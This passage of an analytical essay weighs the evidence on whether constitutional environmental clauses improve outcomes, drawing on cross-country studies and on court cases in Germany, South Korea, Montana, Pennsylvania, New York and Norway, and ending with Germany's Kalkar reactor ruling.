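The first instrument looks the most natural of the three but may be the weakest. Jeffords and Minkler define it as the number of earlier clauses at the time a country wrote its own, which doesn't specify a value for countries that never wrote one. Their averages suggest that they scored those countries as zero. The count averages 20 across 96 countries, of which 57 have a clause. If the other 39 were scored as zero, the average among adopters would be about 34, close to the midpoint of the range from 0 to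 66, as one would expect if countries adopted one after another. The wider sample they use as a check, with adoptions up to 2010, shows the same pattern. If they did score non-adopters as zero, the instrument partly measures whether a country has a clause, and green-minded voters would affect it as much as they affect the clause itself.

The paper reports two standard tests of its instruments, and they pass both. The first shows that the instruments predict clauses well, but an instrument built partly from the clause would almost certainly do so. The second checks whether the three instruments give compatible estimates, but it cannot detect a flaw that they share. Jeffords and Minkler also repeated the analysis with 100 countries and with the 2014 edition of the index, and got estimates of 6.0 and 5.5 points. These results show that the finding does not depend on one set of data, but they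 do not strengthen the evidence of causation, because they rely on the same instruments.

Without the instruments, the difference is 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from about minus 3 to plus 5. That is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or slight harm. Jeffords and Minkler were cautious about recommending a clause, because they had not assessed the costs and thought that some countries might do better to repair their legal institutions first. A country can have good environmental policy without a clause. The United Kingdom, which has no single written constitution, ranked ninth of 132 countries on the index, and Iceland, which had no environmental clause, ranked 13th.

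### Rights to information, participation and justice

One reason for the weak results might be that a right to a healthy environment is too broad to use. Procedural rights are narrower and let people obtain environmental information, take part in decisions or go to court. Gellers and Jeffords (2015), in *Procedural Environmental Rights and Environmental Justice*, compared access to clean water and sanitation in countries with and without such rights in their constitutions. Among 214 countries and territories, 19 had the right to information, 12 the right to participate and 16 the right to justice.

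Only the right to information was clearly associated with better results. Where people had it, the share of the rural population with access to an improved water source was 13 percentage points higher, and the urban share was 4 points higher. The right to participate made no significant difference, and the results for the right to justice were inconsistent. These findings are plausible. A village that can see the test results for its well can take them to a newspaper or a minister, even if it never sues.

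The comparison is very crude, though. Gellers and Jeffords included only the rights themselves, leaving out income and every other factor. They acknowledge that their estimates suffer from omitted-variable bias, meaning that unmeasured differences between countries may explain the results. This bias can be serious. Taken literally, the same tables imply that a right to a healthy environment reduces rural access to water by 9 points, which hardly anyone would believe. When Gellers and Jeffords added more controls, the apparent harm shrank and even became a small, insignificant benefit. The apparent benefit of the right to information comes from the same simple method and only 19 countries, so it justifies little more than further study of such rights.

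Jeffords also followed 190 countries from 1990 to 2012 to test whether environmental clauses have more effect as they get older. Following countries over time allows each to serve partly as its own comparison. In Gellers and Jeffords' summary of the study, access to improved drinking water rose with the age of the clause, while the evidence on sanitation was weak. A gradual effect would make sense, because legislatures and courts take years to act on a clause. But every clause ages by one year each year, and access to water was improving in most of the world anyway, so the finding depends on how well the model separates the two trends.

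James May, a law professor who favours environmental rights, observes in *The Case for Environmental Human Rights* (2021) that little demonstrable evidence links their legal recognition to better environmental outcomes.

More recent work suggests a stronger test. In *The climate mitigation effect of legal institutions*, Long, Zhou and Feng studied specialised environmental courts in China. Because cities set up these courts at different times, the researchers could compare the change in carbon emissions in a city that had just gained a court with the change over the same years in cities still without one. They found that the courts reduced emissions. A national constitutional clause is harder to test this way than a court because it takes effect everywhere in a country on the same day. Others could try the method on the American states, but there have been only six adoptions, five of them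 in the same decade, so they would have little to compare.

### Rights with organisations behind them

Evidence on other rights may show when a clause is likely to work. The results for social rights vary widely. Gellers and Jeffords describe one study of 157 countries in which a constitutional right to health was associated with better health as countries became more democratic, and another that found no link between a right to education and test scores. A third study, co-written by Minkler, credits social rights with reducing poverty, but it too uses instrumental variables.

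Chilton and Versteeg found a more consistent pattern when they compared six political rights, adjusting for how inclined each country was to adopt them. Governments better respected the rights to form unions, form political parties and practise a religion where the constitution protected them. Constitutional protection made no comparable difference for rights that people exercise as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture.

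Their explanation is that the first group of rights gives rise to organizations that defend them. A union has members, money and lawyers, and it knows at once when the government has banned a strike. It also has a strong reason to fight, because losing the right could end the union. Someone whom the police have beaten has as strong a grievance but usually has to find allies first. Strangers who object to the beating must agree that the government broke the rules, and each must expect others to protest too, whereas a union can settle these questions at a meeting.

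Other explanations could also fit the finding. A country with powerful unions is more likely to put union rights into its constitution, and those unions might have defended themselves just as well without the constitutional text. Chilton and Versteeg's method reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

A right to a healthy environment falls between the two groups. Everyone holds it, and no organisation would cease to exist if the government ignored it. But many countries have environmental groups that can monitor the government and, if the law gives them standing, bring cases. On this theory, the same environmental clause should have much less effect in a country where those groups are weak or banned. None of the cross-country studies of environmental clauses described above tests this, but such differences between countries might explain why the studies' averages are so unclear.

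### The cost of a long list

Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that adding rights to a constitution can do harm, not just fail to have an effect. They start from the idea that a constitutional right is a priority the government must respect even when it would rather do something else. A government can honour a few priorities, but if the constitution contains 80, the government will run out of money and staff, and some rights will conflict, so officials have to choose among them. A leader who wants to escape limits on power can then violate one right in the name of another, and critics find it harder to agree that anything unconstitutional has happened.

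Most people don't seem to expect this. In August 2022, weeks before Chile voted on a draft constitution with one of the world's longest lists of rights, Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans. When asked directly, 77 per cent said that more constitutional rights were better. In an experiment, respondents imagined a country that already had a right to healthcare or to gender equality and was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 new rights. On average, they expected the existing right to fare slightly better, regardless of how many were added. Most respondents still planned to vote against the draft, which 62 per cent of voters rejected.

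Chilton and Versteeg counted how many of 102 possible rights each national constitution contained from 1946 to 2018. The median rose from 24 to 44. They compared these totals with the Human Rights Score, which combines several sets of data on how governments treat people, chiefly on abuses such as torture, political killings and political imprisonment. Countries with more constitutional rights had worse scores, even after allowing for income, population and democracy. Countries at the 90th percentile for number of rights scored about half a standard deviation lower than those at the 10th. The relationship was negative in all 73 years, but consistently statistically significant only from about 1980. It was strongest for a group of newer rights that includes environmental ones, but countries with many of these rights tend to have many of every kind.

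Long constitutions may simply be more common in countries with bad governments, so Chilton and Versteeg also looked at what changed when a country adopted a new constitution. They found 96 adoptions with complete data for the five years before and the ten years after, and no other new constitution in that period. Of the new constitutions, 23 contained at least 55 rights and 73 contained fewer. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel before adoption. Afterwards, scores in the group with more rights fell by 0.30 standard deviations relative to the other group.

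The result held up under several checks. The cut-off of 55 rights is arbitrary, so Chilton and Versteeg tried 41 different cut-offs, from the median to the 90th percentile. The estimate was always negative, and it was statistically significant when they defined a long list as roughly the top third or less. It also changed little when they dropped countries whose new constitutions had fewer rights than the old ones, or looked only at adoptions after 1980 or after 1990.

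They do not claim to have proved causation, and say they cannot rule out that something else leads countries both to write long lists of rights and to abuse people. The parallel trends before adoption rule out a steady decline already under way, but not a change of course at adoption. For example, a president who is about to concentrate power might offer voters a generous bill of rights to win support for a new constitution. Scores would look normal until the constitution passed and then fall, but the president's plans would have caused both the list of rights and the decline.

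Their main case study, Russia, shows how the mechanism works but does less to explain the statistics. The 1993 constitution lists many rights, and officials have repeatedly invoked some of them to limit others. After members of the band Pussy Riot performed a protest song in a Moscow cathedral in 2012, a court justified their prison sentences partly by citing the constitutional right to worship. Lawmakers defended a 2017 law that decriminalised some domestic violence as protection for the family, which the constitution also guarantees. But Russia's score had already fallen from about −1.2 to an average of −1.8 in the ten years after 1993, a period that included two wars in Chechnya, and most of the examples come from a decade later. The government also had other ways to restrict rights. It took over the television channel NTV in 2001 through what it called a business dispute, and the constitution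 itself allows limits on rights for reasons such as morality and state security.

The statistics are only weak evidence against adding a single new clause. In the cross-country figures, each additional right is associated with a score about a hundredth of a standard deviation lower, which would be too small to matter even if the relationship were causal. The event study concerns whole constitutions, and the Human Rights Score does not measure pollution or technological risk. The theory is more relevant than these figures. A government can cite any of the other listed rights as a reason for not applying a new clause, so the clause is easier to set aside if it joins a list of 80 rights than if it joins a list of 20.

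### The officials who apply the clause

Comparisons between countries cannot show what a clause does inside a government. For *Why Constitutional Environmental Rights Don't Matter*, Ziaja (2026) asked current and former staff of agencies that manage water and aquatic life in Hawaii and Montana whether the constitution affected their work. Ziaja checked the interviews against agency documents and court cases. Montana has had a constitutional right to a "clean and healthful environment" since its 1972 constitution, and Hawaii added one after a convention in 1978.

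The managers generally regarded the right as unimportant. Other factors influenced their decisions far more, especially their personal values, political and economic pressures on their agencies, and shortages of money and staff. Ziaja compares law to software and an agency's budget and staff to the hardware that runs it. After forty years of cuts to budgets and staff, agencies may be unable to put a new amendment into effect.

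Two other parts of Hawaii's constitutional law did influence the staff there: Native Hawaiians' rights to their cultural practices, and the public trust doctrine. The doctrine comes from the common law and makes the state a trustee that must protect certain natural resources, such as navigable waters, for the public. Ryan (2025) suggests that it may be the original environmental right in the common law, since a duty owed to citizens implies that they have a right to its benefits. Ryan adds that the doctrine and environmental rights are both vague, and that both raise the question of how far judges should go. Greater precision therefore cannot explain why the doctrine had more influence in Hawaii.

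Ziaja traces the doctrine's influence to the institutions that support it. Training on the public trust is mandatory, so managers learn what it requires of them, and many people in Hawaii connect it with Native Hawaiian identity and rights. Organised groups also defend the doctrine. One official, interviewed in May 2022, described environmental groups such as Earthjustice and the Sierra Club as "pretty aggressive" in reminding the government of the trust and suing when necessary. This is close to what Chilton and Versteeg's theory would predict, although they developed it for unions, parties and religious groups.

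The wording may also contribute. Hawaii's environmental right belongs to each person "as defined by laws relating to environmental quality", so a manager who follows the statutes has little reason to look at the constitution separately. The public trust makes the state itself a trustee, which its officials can read as a description of their job. That trust is also in Hawaii's constitution, in a provision that requires the state to conserve natural resources for present and future generations. The study's title therefore overstates its evidence, because Hawaiian managers did respond to constitutional law, though mainly to a state duty that came with training and outside pressure.

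Ziaja's study is also small, covering one kind of agency in two states. Ziaja found interviewees through the contacts of earlier ones, which can produce a group of like-minded people. Agencies in Pennsylvania and New York declined to take part, New York because of pending lawsuits over its new clause, so the study may have missed officials who were thinking hard about such a clause. Interviews also cannot detect an influence that the interviewee doesn't notice. If a legislature tightens a permit law because of the constitution, the manager who applies it will truthfully say that the statute decided the matter. Boyd's finding on 78 countries is therefore compatible with Ziaja's finding that managers were indifferent, because a constitutional right can shape a statute without mattering to the officials who apply it.

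The influence can also run from an agency to the courts, though it may take decades. In the early 1980s, Pennsylvania's environmental department hung posters of the state's environmental amendment in its building, though the amendment then rarely helped anyone win a case. John Dernbach, a young lawyer there, read the words every day and began to wonder what would happen if judges treated them as law. Pennsylvania's highest court later relied on his articles when it gave the amendment real force.

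## How courts have used environmental clauses against statutes, and how legislatures answered

Pennsylvania's courts have used an environmental clause against a statute, and since 2021 so have courts in Germany, South Korea and Montana. Courts in Norway and New York have refused to use their clauses as campaigners asked. These cases can be better evidence of constraint than comparisons between countries, because anyone can read the statute as it stood before the ruling and as the legislature rewrote it afterwards. But they are a biased sample, because lawyers write far more about famous victories than about suits that judges dismiss briefly.

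The cases follow much the same steps. Judges decide who may sue, which words of the constitution they can enforce, how closely to examine the statute and what to order, and then the legislature responds. The German case is worth following in full because its reasoning is the most elaborate and even specialists misreport it.

### Who could sue in Germany

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits until then for sectors such as transport and buildings. It also committed Germany to pursue climate neutrality, meaning no net emissions, by 2050, but gave no figures for the years after 2030. The government was to set those later by ordinance, a rule that ministers issue under powers from parliament.

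Complainants including German teenagers, residents of the North Sea islands, people in Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations told the Federal Constitutional Court that the limits were too generous. The court ruled on their complaints in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, usually called *Neubauer* after the activist Luisa Neubauer.

In Germany a person can challenge a statute directly only by claiming that it violates one of their own constitutional rights. Article 20a places a duty on the state but gives individuals no such right. The court noted that parliament had considered creating one in the constitutional reforms of 1994 and decided against it. The court dismissed the complaint that the two associations brought as "advocates of nature" because German law does not recognize that kind of standing. No one could sue on behalf of the unborn either, because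 in the court's view they do not yet hold rights.

The individuals living in Germany could sue because they had ordinary rights to life, health, property and freedom. The court allowed this even though the act affected everyone else in the country too. It also did not make them wait until 2031, because nobody can remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, and a complaint made then might come too late.

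### Three arguments, of which one succeeded

The complainants relied mainly on the duty to protect. The court agreed that the right to life and health obliges the state to protect people from climate change, whoever causes it. But parliament chooses the means, so the court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. The court found no breach of this duty because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and had a statute that aimed at climate neutrality.

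The court then held that Article 20a requires the state to take climate action, that climate neutrality is part of the aim, and that judges can enforce the article. This was a large step for a state-duty clause. To make the duty measurable, the court used the goal parliament had written into the act, which was to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. A temperature limit implies a budget for the carbon dioxide Germany can still emit, which the German Advisory Council on the Environment had put at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The act would have let the country use up most of that by 2030. Even so, the court found no breach of Article 20a, because the estimate was uncertain and the duty has to be balanced against other constitutional interests, although it carries more weight as climate change gets worse.

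The act failed on future freedom. The argument runs as follows:

1. Article 20a will eventually oblige the state to end almost all carbon dioxide emissions.
2. Nearly everything people do causes emissions, directly or indirectly, so ending them restricts freedoms that the Basic Law protects.
3. The budget is finite. Each tonne that the act allows before 2030 leaves less for later, and less time to develop alternatives such as carbon-free transport.
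4. The limits up to 2030 therefore already affect people's freedom after 2030, and the state has to justify that effect now.
5. Any restriction on freedom must be proportionate. One generation may not use up most of the budget at little cost to itself and leave the next with drastic cuts.
6. The act had no adequate plan for the years after 2030 that would reduce this risk, so it violated the complainants' rights.

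Article 20a is a premise of this argument, but it is not the rule that parliament broke. It made later restrictions legally certain, where otherwise they could only have been predicted from guesses about future politics. Without the rights to freedom, nobody would have had standing to complain. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* lists Article 20a and the right to life and health as the provisions the act violated, but the court rejected both claims.

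Oddly, the reasoning protects people's freedom to go on emitting for a while, so the injury comes from future climate policy rather than from climate change. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use this argument because no German law will ever ration their emissions, even though they may suffer far more from warming than most Germans will. The argument also depends on a finite budget and irreversible emissions, features that many other risks lack.

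The court left the act in force but gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to set out how the targets would continue after 2030. Parliament had to fix the permitted amounts by statute and could not simply approve the government's figures. In a 1978 nuclear case, the court had accepted that regulators can sometimes protect people better than a detailed statute when knowledge changes quickly. It held that this reasoning did not apply here because the targets were meant to prompt new technology rather than keep up with it.

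### Tighter German targets and looser duties

In an order announced on 29 April 2021, the court partially upheld the constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act. On 24 June, the Bundestag passed a stricter act. It required emissions cuts of 65 per cent by 2030 and 88 per cent by 2040, set yearly targets for the 2030s, and brought the deadline for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

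The order led directly to the targets for the 2030s, which the court had demanded and the government had meant to set later. The new 2030 target is harder to attribute to the order, because the court had not objected to the old target of 55 per cent. The EU had just agreed to raise its own 2030 target from 40 to at least 55 per cent, so Germany would have had to do more in any case. A federal election was also due in September, and the Greens were doing well in the polls. The order most likely brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

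The Bundestag later weakened enforcement of the targets. Under the 2021 act, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit had to present an emergency programme within three months. Transport kept missing its limit, and environmental associations sued. Associations that cannot bring a constitutional complaint can often sue under ordinary environmental statutes. In November 2023 a higher administrative court in Berlin ordered the government to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings. The Bundestag changed the rule the following spring. Since July 2024 the government has had to act only if projected emissions for all sectors together exceed the overall limit two years in a row.

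This amendment kept the targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045. In March 2025 parliament also put the 2045 date into the Basic Law, but only to describe what a special investment fund may pay for. *Neubauer* did not clearly prevent the loosening, because the court had asked for a path for reducing emissions and had found no violation in how Germany was carrying out its existing targets.

Two attempts to extend the order failed in 2022. In January the court turned away complaints that several German states lacked adequate climate laws, because no state has its own emissions budget. In December it declined to hear a complaint about the lack of a general speed limit on motorways. Greenpeace and the environmental and development group Germanwatch challenged the 2024 amendment in September 2024.

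More complaints reached the court in the autumn of 2026. Kirchner's *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz* (2026) describes a challenge by four young tenants and the association Deutsche Umwelthilfe to a new buildings law, which they say would allow fossil-fuel heating for decades. Rhein-Zeitung's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2026) reports that several complainants from the 2021 case filed another complaint on 30 November. They object to the buildings law, subsidies for gas power stations and a law on carbon capture and storage, according to Jendrischik's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz* (2026). The environmental association BUND, one of the complainants, again bases its case on freedom. But these laws affect whether the targets are met and do not set them, so the complainants need the court to go further than it did in 2021.

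### South Korea's missed deadline

South Korea's case resembles the German one, but its constitution gives citizens a right to a healthy and pleasant environment. About 200 people, including young activists and some infants, filed petitions from 2020 onwards, according to The Japan Times (2024). They challenged a 2021 framework act that, like Germany's, set a goal for 2030 and promised neutrality by 2050 but gave no figures for the years between.

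On 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court of Korea (2024) held that Article 8(1) of the act did not conform to the constitution. It kept the provision in force and gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to amend it. The court did not object to the 2030 goal of cutting emissions by 40 per cent from 2018 levels. According to International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*, the order required the new targets for 2031 to 2049 to be based on scientific facts, international standards and the country's fair share of global efforts.

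The Assembly missed the deadline by six months. Kim Sung-hwan, the climate minister, told reporters in June 2026 that neither the parties nor the ministries had agreed (Kim Eun-jae, 2026, *Segye Ilbo*). The Korea Times (2024) had warned that the law would lose its effect if the Assembly missed the deadline. The court had little else to threaten the Assembly with, but the penalty was strange because losing the provision would have removed the country's only existing target and hurt the people who had won the case.

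In July the speaker of the Assembly promised to get the bill through by the end of August, and both main parties backed it in a subcommittee, according to Financial News (2026). The Assembly passed it on 26 August 2026. The government must also now draw up an emissions reduction plan every five years, as Choi (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim.

The amended act sets ranges instead of single figures. Enerdata's *South Korea legally binds its climate targets for 2035-2045 period* (2026) lists cuts from 2018 levels of 53 to 61 per cent by 2035, 69 to 80 per cent by 2040 and 84 to 90 per cent by 2045. The lower figures follow a straight line from 2018 emissions to zero in 2050. For example, 17 of the 32 years, or 53 per cent, will have passed by 2035. Under the higher figures, more of the cuts come early.

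If emissions fell in straight lines between the target years, the lower end of the range of reduction targets would allow about 3.5 times the country's 2018 emissions between 2035 and 2050, while the upper end would allow about 2.5 times. Hankyoreh 21 (2026), a Korean weekly, reports that the emissions trading system and other main regulations follow the lower targets, and that 77.9 per cent of a citizens' panel convened by the Assembly had preferred early cuts. A coalition of climate groups called the upper targets a deception, because the law does not require anyone to meet them.

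The court had also said that the state should not push an excessive burden onto future generations, so the critics may well sue again. Their case would be harder than in 2024, when they could point to a gap in the act, because they would now have to persuade judges that 53 per cent is too low.

### Montana's ban on climate reviews

The Montana Environmental Policy Act requires state agencies to study the environmental effects of a mine or power station before permitting it. In 2011 the legislature excluded "actual or potential impacts beyond Montana's borders" from these studies, as quoted in For the Generations' *Held v. State of Montana*. In April 2023 a judge cancelled the air permit for a gas plant at Laurel because the state had ignored the plant's effect on the climate. Within weeks, the legislature passed a law that expressly stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in most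 reviews.

Sixteen young people who had been suing the state since 2020 expanded their case, *Held v. Montana*, to challenge the new wording. They relied on the state constitution, which gives people a right to a clean and healthful environment and requires the state and each person to "maintain and improve" it. They won in August 2023 after a seven-day trial, and the state appealed.

The state's lawyers said little in defence of the ban itself. According to University College Cork's *Held v Montana*, they argued that it had not caused the plaintiffs' injuries and that lifting it would not remedy them. They did not defend a second provision, which had prevented courts from halting projects on climate grounds. The argument about causes was serious because Montana's share of the world's emissions is tiny. Parsons Behle's *Montana Supreme Court Affirms Right to a Stable Climate System* quotes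 the court's answer, that its focus was "not on redressing climate change, but on redressing [Plaintiffs'] constitutional injuries". On this reasoning, a court can remedy the constitutional injury by striking down the law, even if doing so has no effect on the climate.

Having an environmental clause matters a good deal in these cases. In June 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by 22 young activists against President Trump's energy orders, holding that courts lack the power to grant what they wanted (Montana Public Radio, *Appeals court rejects challenge to Trump energy policies*, 2026). The US Constitution has no such clause, and federal courts are stricter about whether a ruling would help the plaintiff.

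Montana's courts also examine statutes much more closely than Germany's court did under the duty to protect. Since a 1999 case they have treated the environmental right as fundamental, so a law that infringes it survives only if the state shows a compelling reason for it and has made it as narrow as possible. On 18 December 2024 the Montana Supreme Court (2024) ruled six to one for the plaintiffs and forbade the state to apply the ban. According to News From The States, the majority used transcripts of the 1972 constitutional convention to establish how strong a protection the delegates wanted. The court limited its decision to environmental reviews and did not rule on the state's energy policy as a whole.

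The legislature responded in 2025 by narrowing the reviews instead of restoring the ban. One act requires agencies to assess greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel projects but excludes emissions further up or down the supply chain, such as those from burning exported coal. A second stresses that the reviews are meant to inform officials, not to regulate companies. A third bars the state from setting stricter air-quality standards than the federal government's. Shanahan, Dillon and Poteat's *A Changing Regulatory Climate in Montana* describes the legislature as having taken steps to implement *Held*, although agencies were still waiting for formal guidance. That description is generous, because legislators required the analysis the court had asked for but ensured that officials could do little with the results.

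Campaigners have since tried to extend the ruling beyond permits. In October 2026, a coalition sued the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, after it rejected a petition to consider climate impacts (Juhlin, 2026, *Montana PSC sued over climate change*). The plaintiffs included more than a dozen organisations (Weiss, 2026, *Groups sue state utility board to force action on climate change*). The next month, groups dropped their long-running case against the Laurel plant after the state reviewed its air pollution further (Tollefson, 2026, *Environmental groups drop lawsuit over Laurel gas plant*). A duty to study pollution can make officials examine it, but they may still approve the plant.

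### Pennsylvania's forty idle years

Pennsylvania's voters approved an environmental clause in the state constitution in 1971 by about four to one. It gives the people a right to clean air and pure water, and makes the state trustee of public natural resources for everyone, including "generations yet to come". Court decisions over the next few years left the clause with almost no practical effect.

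Pennsylvania sued under its environmental clause to stop a private observation tower beside the Gettysburg battlefield, and lost in 1973. Two judges on the state's highest court thought that the clause had no force until the legislature passed a law to put it into effect. In the same year, a lower court heard *Payne v. Kassab*, a case about widening a street through a park in Wilkes-Barre, and devised a test that judges used for the next four decades. They asked whether the government had followed the relevant statutes, whether it had made a reasonable effort to limit the damage, and whether the harm clearly outweighed the benefits. A government that had obeyed its own statutes nearly always passed, so the test could hardly be used to strike down a statute.

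A 2012 Pennsylvania act on shale gas required towns to allow drilling in every zoning district, including residential ones. Several towns sued, along with an environmental group and a doctor, and in December 2013 the state's highest court struck down the act's main zoning rules in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth*. Four of the six judges agreed on the result, but only three relied on the environmental clause, so their reasoning did not yet bind other courts.

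A majority of the court adopted it in June 2017. The state had leased public forests to gas companies, and the legislature had moved part of the income into the general budget. The Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation argued that the money belonged to the trust. The court agreed in substance, abandoned the *Payne* test and applied the ordinary law of private trusts. A trustee who sells timber from a child's estate may not spend the proceeds on purposes outside the trust, and the court applied the same rule to the state's gas royalties from public land.

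Legislators lost a source of general revenue, but the loss may have been smaller than it seemed. In 2022 the court allowed them to use the same gas money for the running costs of the state's conservation department. They could then spend less general tax money on the department, which leaves the overall budget much as it was.

The text of the clause did not change between 1973 and 2017, so the difference in the rulings came from the judges, the scholarship they read and the size of the gas boom. A clause that has had no effect for decades may therefore still become important. But this is little help to anyone who wants protection in the first decade after adoption, because the early rulings determined which cases lawyers thought worth bringing.

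### Suing over a private polluter, and Norway's high threshold

New York's clause, which voters approved in 2021, gives each person a right to clean air and water and a healthful environment, but does not specify against whom. Residents near the High Acres landfill outside Rochester tested the clause by suing over smells and gas from the site. They sued the state, which issues the landfill's permit; New York City, which sends rubbish there; and the company that runs it.

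A trial judge dismissed the claims against the company and the city but allowed the one against the state. In July 2024 an appeals court dismissed that claim too. It held that state officials decide whether to enforce the law against a private company, and that the clause does not let judges force them to do so. On this reading, New Yorkers can use the clause to challenge what the state does, but not its failure to stop somebody else. German and South Korean law fill this gap with a duty to protect, even if judges there apply it leniently. Without such a duty, a rights clause does little for the neighbours of a polluting company when the permit is lawful and the regulator does nothing.

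Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the constitution's environmental clause covers climate change, but declined to intervene when Greenpeace and a Norwegian youth organisation used it to challenge ten licences the government had granted in 2016 for oil exploration in the Barents Sea. The clause, Article 112, gives people a right to a healthy environment. It also requires the state to manage natural resources with future generations in mind and to take measures to put these principles into practice.

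In December 2020 the court ruled against them. It held that judges can set aside a decision of parliament under Article 112 only if parliament has grossly neglected its duties. Norway's parliament had debated the licensing round and repeatedly voted down proposals to stop it, so the case fell far short of that threshold. The court also thought that officials could consider the emissions from burning exported oil later, when a company applied to develop a field. Four of the fifteen judges disagreed on this point and would have required officials to assess those emissions before granting the licences.

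Campaigners in Norway have gained more from the duty to assess emissions, which had been postponed to the production stage, than from the constitutional environmental right itself. In January 2024 the Oslo District Court held that the government's approvals for three oil and gas fields were invalid because officials had not assessed emissions from burning the fuel. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the granting of the original licences, but it too expected states to make such assessments before allowing production.

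### Why some cases changed statutes

| Case | Clause type | Standing | Remedy | Legislative response | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 | State duty, combined with rights to freedom | Individuals in Germany, not associations | Targets after 2030, by the end of 2022 | Stricter act within eight weeks | Main targets kept, sector duties loosened in 2024 |
| South Korea, 2024 | Rights clause | Individuals, including children | Targets for 2031–2049, by February 2026 | Amendment in August 2026, at the lower end of what campaigners wanted | Too recent to judge |
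| Montana, 2024 | Rights clause with a state duty | Young residents | Ban on climate reviews void | Narrower reviews from 2025 | Ruling stands, with disputes over its reach |
| Pennsylvania, 2013 and 2017 | Rights clause with a public trust | Towns, residents and an environmental group | Zoning rules void, limits on use of gas income | Gas income pays for the conservation department | Trust standard still applies |
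| New York, 2024 | Rights clause | Neighbours of a landfill | None | None needed | Not applicable |
| Norway, 2020 | Rights clause with a state duty | Environmental groups | None | None needed | High threshold still applies to parliament |

Neither the type of clause nor standing explains the results. Germany's Article 20a gives nobody a right, yet it helped to change a statute. New York's constitution does contain an explicit right, but it did not help the people beside the landfill. The Norwegian groups had standing and still lost on the substance.

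The plaintiffs' requests explain more. In all four places where a statute changed, they could point to a particular text that prohibited something, left something out or sent money to the wrong place. A court can strike down a ban on studying emissions without deciding how much anyone may emit, and it can tell parliament to set targets for the 2030s without choosing the figures. Judges were much less willing to decide how much protection is enough, even in cases that campaigners won. The German court accepted the 55 per cent target, and the South Korean court accepted 40 per cent. Judges were just as reluctant to make officials act against a third party.

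Courts may prefer such limited orders partly because legislatures will obey them, as Schroeder's model of a cautious court would predict. None of the four legislatures ignored the ruling for good or amended the environmental clause to escape it, as parliaments in India and Austria used to do. But they did choose how far to comply. Germany's parliament went beyond the order when stricter targets were popular and the EU was demanding them anyway. South Korea's tied its regulations to the weakest path in its own law, and Montana's kept the reviews but reduced what they could influence. In each of these places, the clause required the statute to deal with the problem, but the legislative majority at the time largely decided how strictly it would do so.

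## How courts treat laws on technologies whose risks are uncertain

In the climate cases, judges could start from a temperature limit and an estimate of how much carbon dioxide a country had left to emit. Legislators have no such figures when they first face a new kind of reactor or a genetically modified crop. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court began to deal with such technologies in the 1970s, long before Article 20a existed. Since 2005, France's Constitutional Council has had an article to apply that was written specifically for uncertain environmental risks.

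### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder turns uranium into plutonium as it runs and can make more fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only by taking every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The appeals court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought this standard was too vague for a technology that relied on plutonium. It asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament had to write more specific criteria.

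In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It agreed that only parliament, not a minister or regulator, may decide whether to permit nuclear power, because the choice so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. But parliament had already made that choice by passing the act, which also covered breeder reactors.

The court then considered how much detail the act needed. It compared three ways in which a statute can refer to technical knowledge:

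- "Generally recognized technical rules": officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, but the rules lag behind new technology.
- "State of the art": a method can count before the profession has generally accepted it, which makes the facts harder for officials and judges to establish.
- "Existing scientific knowledge": officials have to keep up with the research itself.

Parliament had chosen the most demanding standard, "existing scientific knowledge", and the court thought this standard protected people best. The court wrote that rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". Suppose the act had instead specified the thickness of a reactor's steel vessel, and researchers later discovered a new way for such vessels to crack. An operator who met the specification could claim a licence until parliament amended the act. Under the act's actual, open wording,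 the regulator has to demand new precautions as soon as scientists know they are necessary.

The court admitted that this approach has drawbacks. Agencies and judges have to make up for what it called a "regulatory deficit", and nobody can be sure in advance what the law requires. The argument also depends on a regulator that follows the science and wants to act on it. A regulator close to the industry can interpret "necessary" in the industry's favor, whereas a specific requirement, such as the thickness of a steel plate, is easy for anyone to check. But for a fast-changing technology with a competent regulator, the court seems right. Its reasoning is an even stronger argument against putting technical details in a constitution.

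The court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the worse the accident would be. It did not require zero risk, which no regulator can achieve. The court gave no formula, but a simple one would keep the expected harm constant. For example, if a regulator tolerates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people, the expected harm is 0.01 deaths a year. An accident that kills 10,000 people could then have a yearly probability of no more than one in a million. A more cautious regulator could require the probability to fall faster than the harm rises.

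Parliament's choice was also provisional. If unforeseen developments call the basis of a law into question, the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine it. Every branch of the state has to try to recognise dangers in time. But the court left it to the "responsible political organs" to judge whether a danger had become probable enough to require action, so parliament largely decides for itself when its duty begins. The court also declined to hear evidence on the long-term effects of breeders. Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament would not decide on commercial use before the 1990s. The court held that judges should not replace the politicians' assessment with their own, because no legal criteria exist for such a decision.

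The builders finished the reactor in the 1980s, but it never produced any power. The state government withheld the operating permit, costs rose, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### The duty to protect

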